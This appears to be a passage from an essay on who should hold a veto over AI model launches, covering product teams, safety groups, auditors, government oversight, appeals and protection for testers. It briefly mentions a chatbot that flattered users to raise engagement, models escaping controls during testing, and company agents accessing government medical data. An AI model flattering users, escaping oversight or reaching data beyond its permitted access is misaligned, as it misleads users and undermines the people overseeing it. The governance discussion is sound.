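The order of events also suggests that the council had no veto. OpenAI announced the mode before it had dealt with the advisers' concerns, and kept the plan for some time despite their warnings. People who can only advise may eventually get their way, especially when a project runs into other trouble, but they can't count on it.

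### Disagreement inside the companies

Treating "the reviewers" as a single group can hide much disagreement among them. OpenAI says some of its testers had doubts about HH, which suggests that others didn't. Researchers also raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, though their colleagues may not all have agreed.

Colleagues who agree that a model is dangerous may still disagree about when to stop developing it. A veto over public launches would do nothing about a model that escapes its controls during testing. That kind of danger requires a much earlier stopping point, such as OpenAI's pauses in training.

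Employees know things that outsiders don't, and many of them make money when their employer succeeds, so their doubts about a launch go against their financial interests. But they work together and read the same test results, so doubts from many employees may provide little more evidence than doubts from a few.

A company's experts may disagree about a launch, so the company has to decide beforehand whose objection can stop it and who can lift the stop.

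### Who could hold the veto

Product leaders are the obvious candidates to hold the veto because they know what users want and what a delay costs. They should be able to stop a launch, but not to dismiss someone else's objection on their own, because they also have the most to gain from launching. HH, for example, improved the return rates that the ChatGPT team was watching. A manager with a growth target can sincerely believe that a vague warning isn't serious.

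A separate safety group has less reason to hurry than the product team, but it might object too often, because people will blame it for a bad launch and rarely notice a good model that it held back needlessly. It also works for the same chief executive as the product team, and that executive can cut its budget or replace its head. A company can reduce both problems by having the group report to the board and by keeping a record of its false alarms.

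Outside auditors don't depend on the launch, but they may depend on the company that chooses and pays them, because it can choose a more lenient auditor next time. They also see mostly what the company shows them, and an auditor who arrives two weeks before a launch won't know the earlier models well enough to sense that something is wrong with a new one. They are better placed to check whether the company followed its own procedure, for instance whether it set the limits before seeing the results and whether anyone altered a reviewer's rating.

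Only a government can bind every company at once and demand documents. But its officials may know less about the models and take longer. Their power over a chatbot's personality would also be troubling, because an official who could block a model for its tone could also block it for its politics.

#### Whether a company should decide alone

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, an article in Transformer, Jackson (2026) approves of OpenAI's decision but argues that the company shouldn't have been the one to make it. The best model on the market is worth a great deal of money, and some users responded to the cancellation by promising to switch to Anthropic. Even if OpenAI keeps behaving well, its competitors may take advantage of the delay. Jackson also thinks OpenAI has given people specific reasons for distrust. He writes that when its agents got into Australian government medical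 data, the company seemingly didn't tell officials for weeks. He wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

Several academics took a similar view in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said such choices need independent oversight. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted enforceable rules, led by governments, not AI companies.

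A reader replied to Jackson that only a model's creator can decide not to release it. This is a weak argument, because carmakers also create their cars and still have to meet safety standards. A stronger reply is that OpenAI knew enough to make the decision and made it, while an outside body might have learned of the faults only from the company's own tests. An outside veto would also delay every release, including those that would help people, and might encourage companies to treat official approval as the end of their responsibility. Large companies could shape the rules to suit themselves, as Barez, who favours outside evaluation, also warned.

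These are good reasons to keep the company's veto, but not to make it the only one. Even if a government can block a dangerous launch, the company can still block it first. The reply is much more convincing against a broad outside veto than a narrow one, because each additional check stops some good releases by mistake. Governments could reasonably hold a veto over severe harms that spread beyond a product's users, such as a model that attacks other people's computers. A company's own reviewers can judge faster whether a chatbot flatters its users too much, and outsiders can check that nobody ignored the reviewers.

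This division leaves a gap for products like a flattering chatbot, which could do moderate harm to millions of people while the company would profit from it. For such harms, requiring companies to publish their test results might be enough, since users and journalists could then compare one release with the next. They could also have compared the honesty of GPT-6.1 Astra with that of GPT-6.2.

### Making the veto work

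Whoever holds the veto, and anyone who overrules them, should have to give reasons in writing. A reviewer's note would name the behaviour, the rule it breaks and the conversations that show it, or say that the reviewer can't yet explain the problem. The manager's note would explain why the launch should go ahead anyway. With dated notes, OpenAI and the reporters who investigated HH could hardly have given such different impressions of how specific the testers' warning was. The notes would also give a company the log it needs to calibrate its reviewers.

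The team that built the model should be able to appeal, preferably to people who haven't heard the first verdict. The strong reviewers from the earlier example flag 60% of bad releases and 10% of good ones. Suppose that, as under the old olive oil rule, a flagged model can launch only if two new, equally accurate panels both clear it. The veto would then stand for 0.6 × (1 − 0.4²), or about 50%, of bad releases and 0.1 × (1 − 0.9²), or 1.9%, of good ones. The company would lose about a sixth of its correct vetoes and avoid four-fifths of its false alarms.

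In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates, 50 of them bad, the strong reviewers' vetoes prevented harm equal to 300 delays and caused 125 delays, for a net benefit of 175. With appeals, they would prevent about 252 and cause about 43, for a net benefit of 209. But if every team appealed and each appeal took more than about a quarter as long as an ordinary delay, the waiting would cancel out the improvement. Even with appeals, the weak reviewers' vetoes would do more harm than they prevented.

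Appeals are much less useful if all three panels learned from the same examples and make the same mistakes. The EU's rule that at least one counter-assessment should come from the producing country presumably reassured producers that a foreign panel wouldn't have the final say. An AI company could similarly let the product team choose one of the two appeal panels from an approved list.

A deadline keeps a hold from becoming a rejection that nobody has justified, but the company has to decide what happens if the deadline passes without an answer. If the model launches automatically, a team that wants to launch can get its way by handing over the conversations late. If the hold continues automatically, a reviewer can block the model indefinitely by never finishing the test. A reasonable compromise is to end the hold by default for mild and reversible faults, continue it for severe ones, and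 require whichever side caused the delay to explain it to the board.

None of this helps if people are afraid to object. A junior tester may be criticising the work of someone who influences their promotion, days before a launch that will raise the value of everyone's shares. The company should let testers record concerns without their manager's approval, send serious ones directly to the board, and forbid retaliation even against people who turn out to be wrong. Employees also need a way to report severe dangers to a regulator without breaking a confidentiality agreement.

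A company needs to know how often each reviewer raises false alarms, but if it uses that figure to set pay, reviewers will learn to keep quiet about anything they can't prove. The panel leader can use the record to decide how much weight to give a warning and who needs more training, without sharing it with whoever sets salaries.
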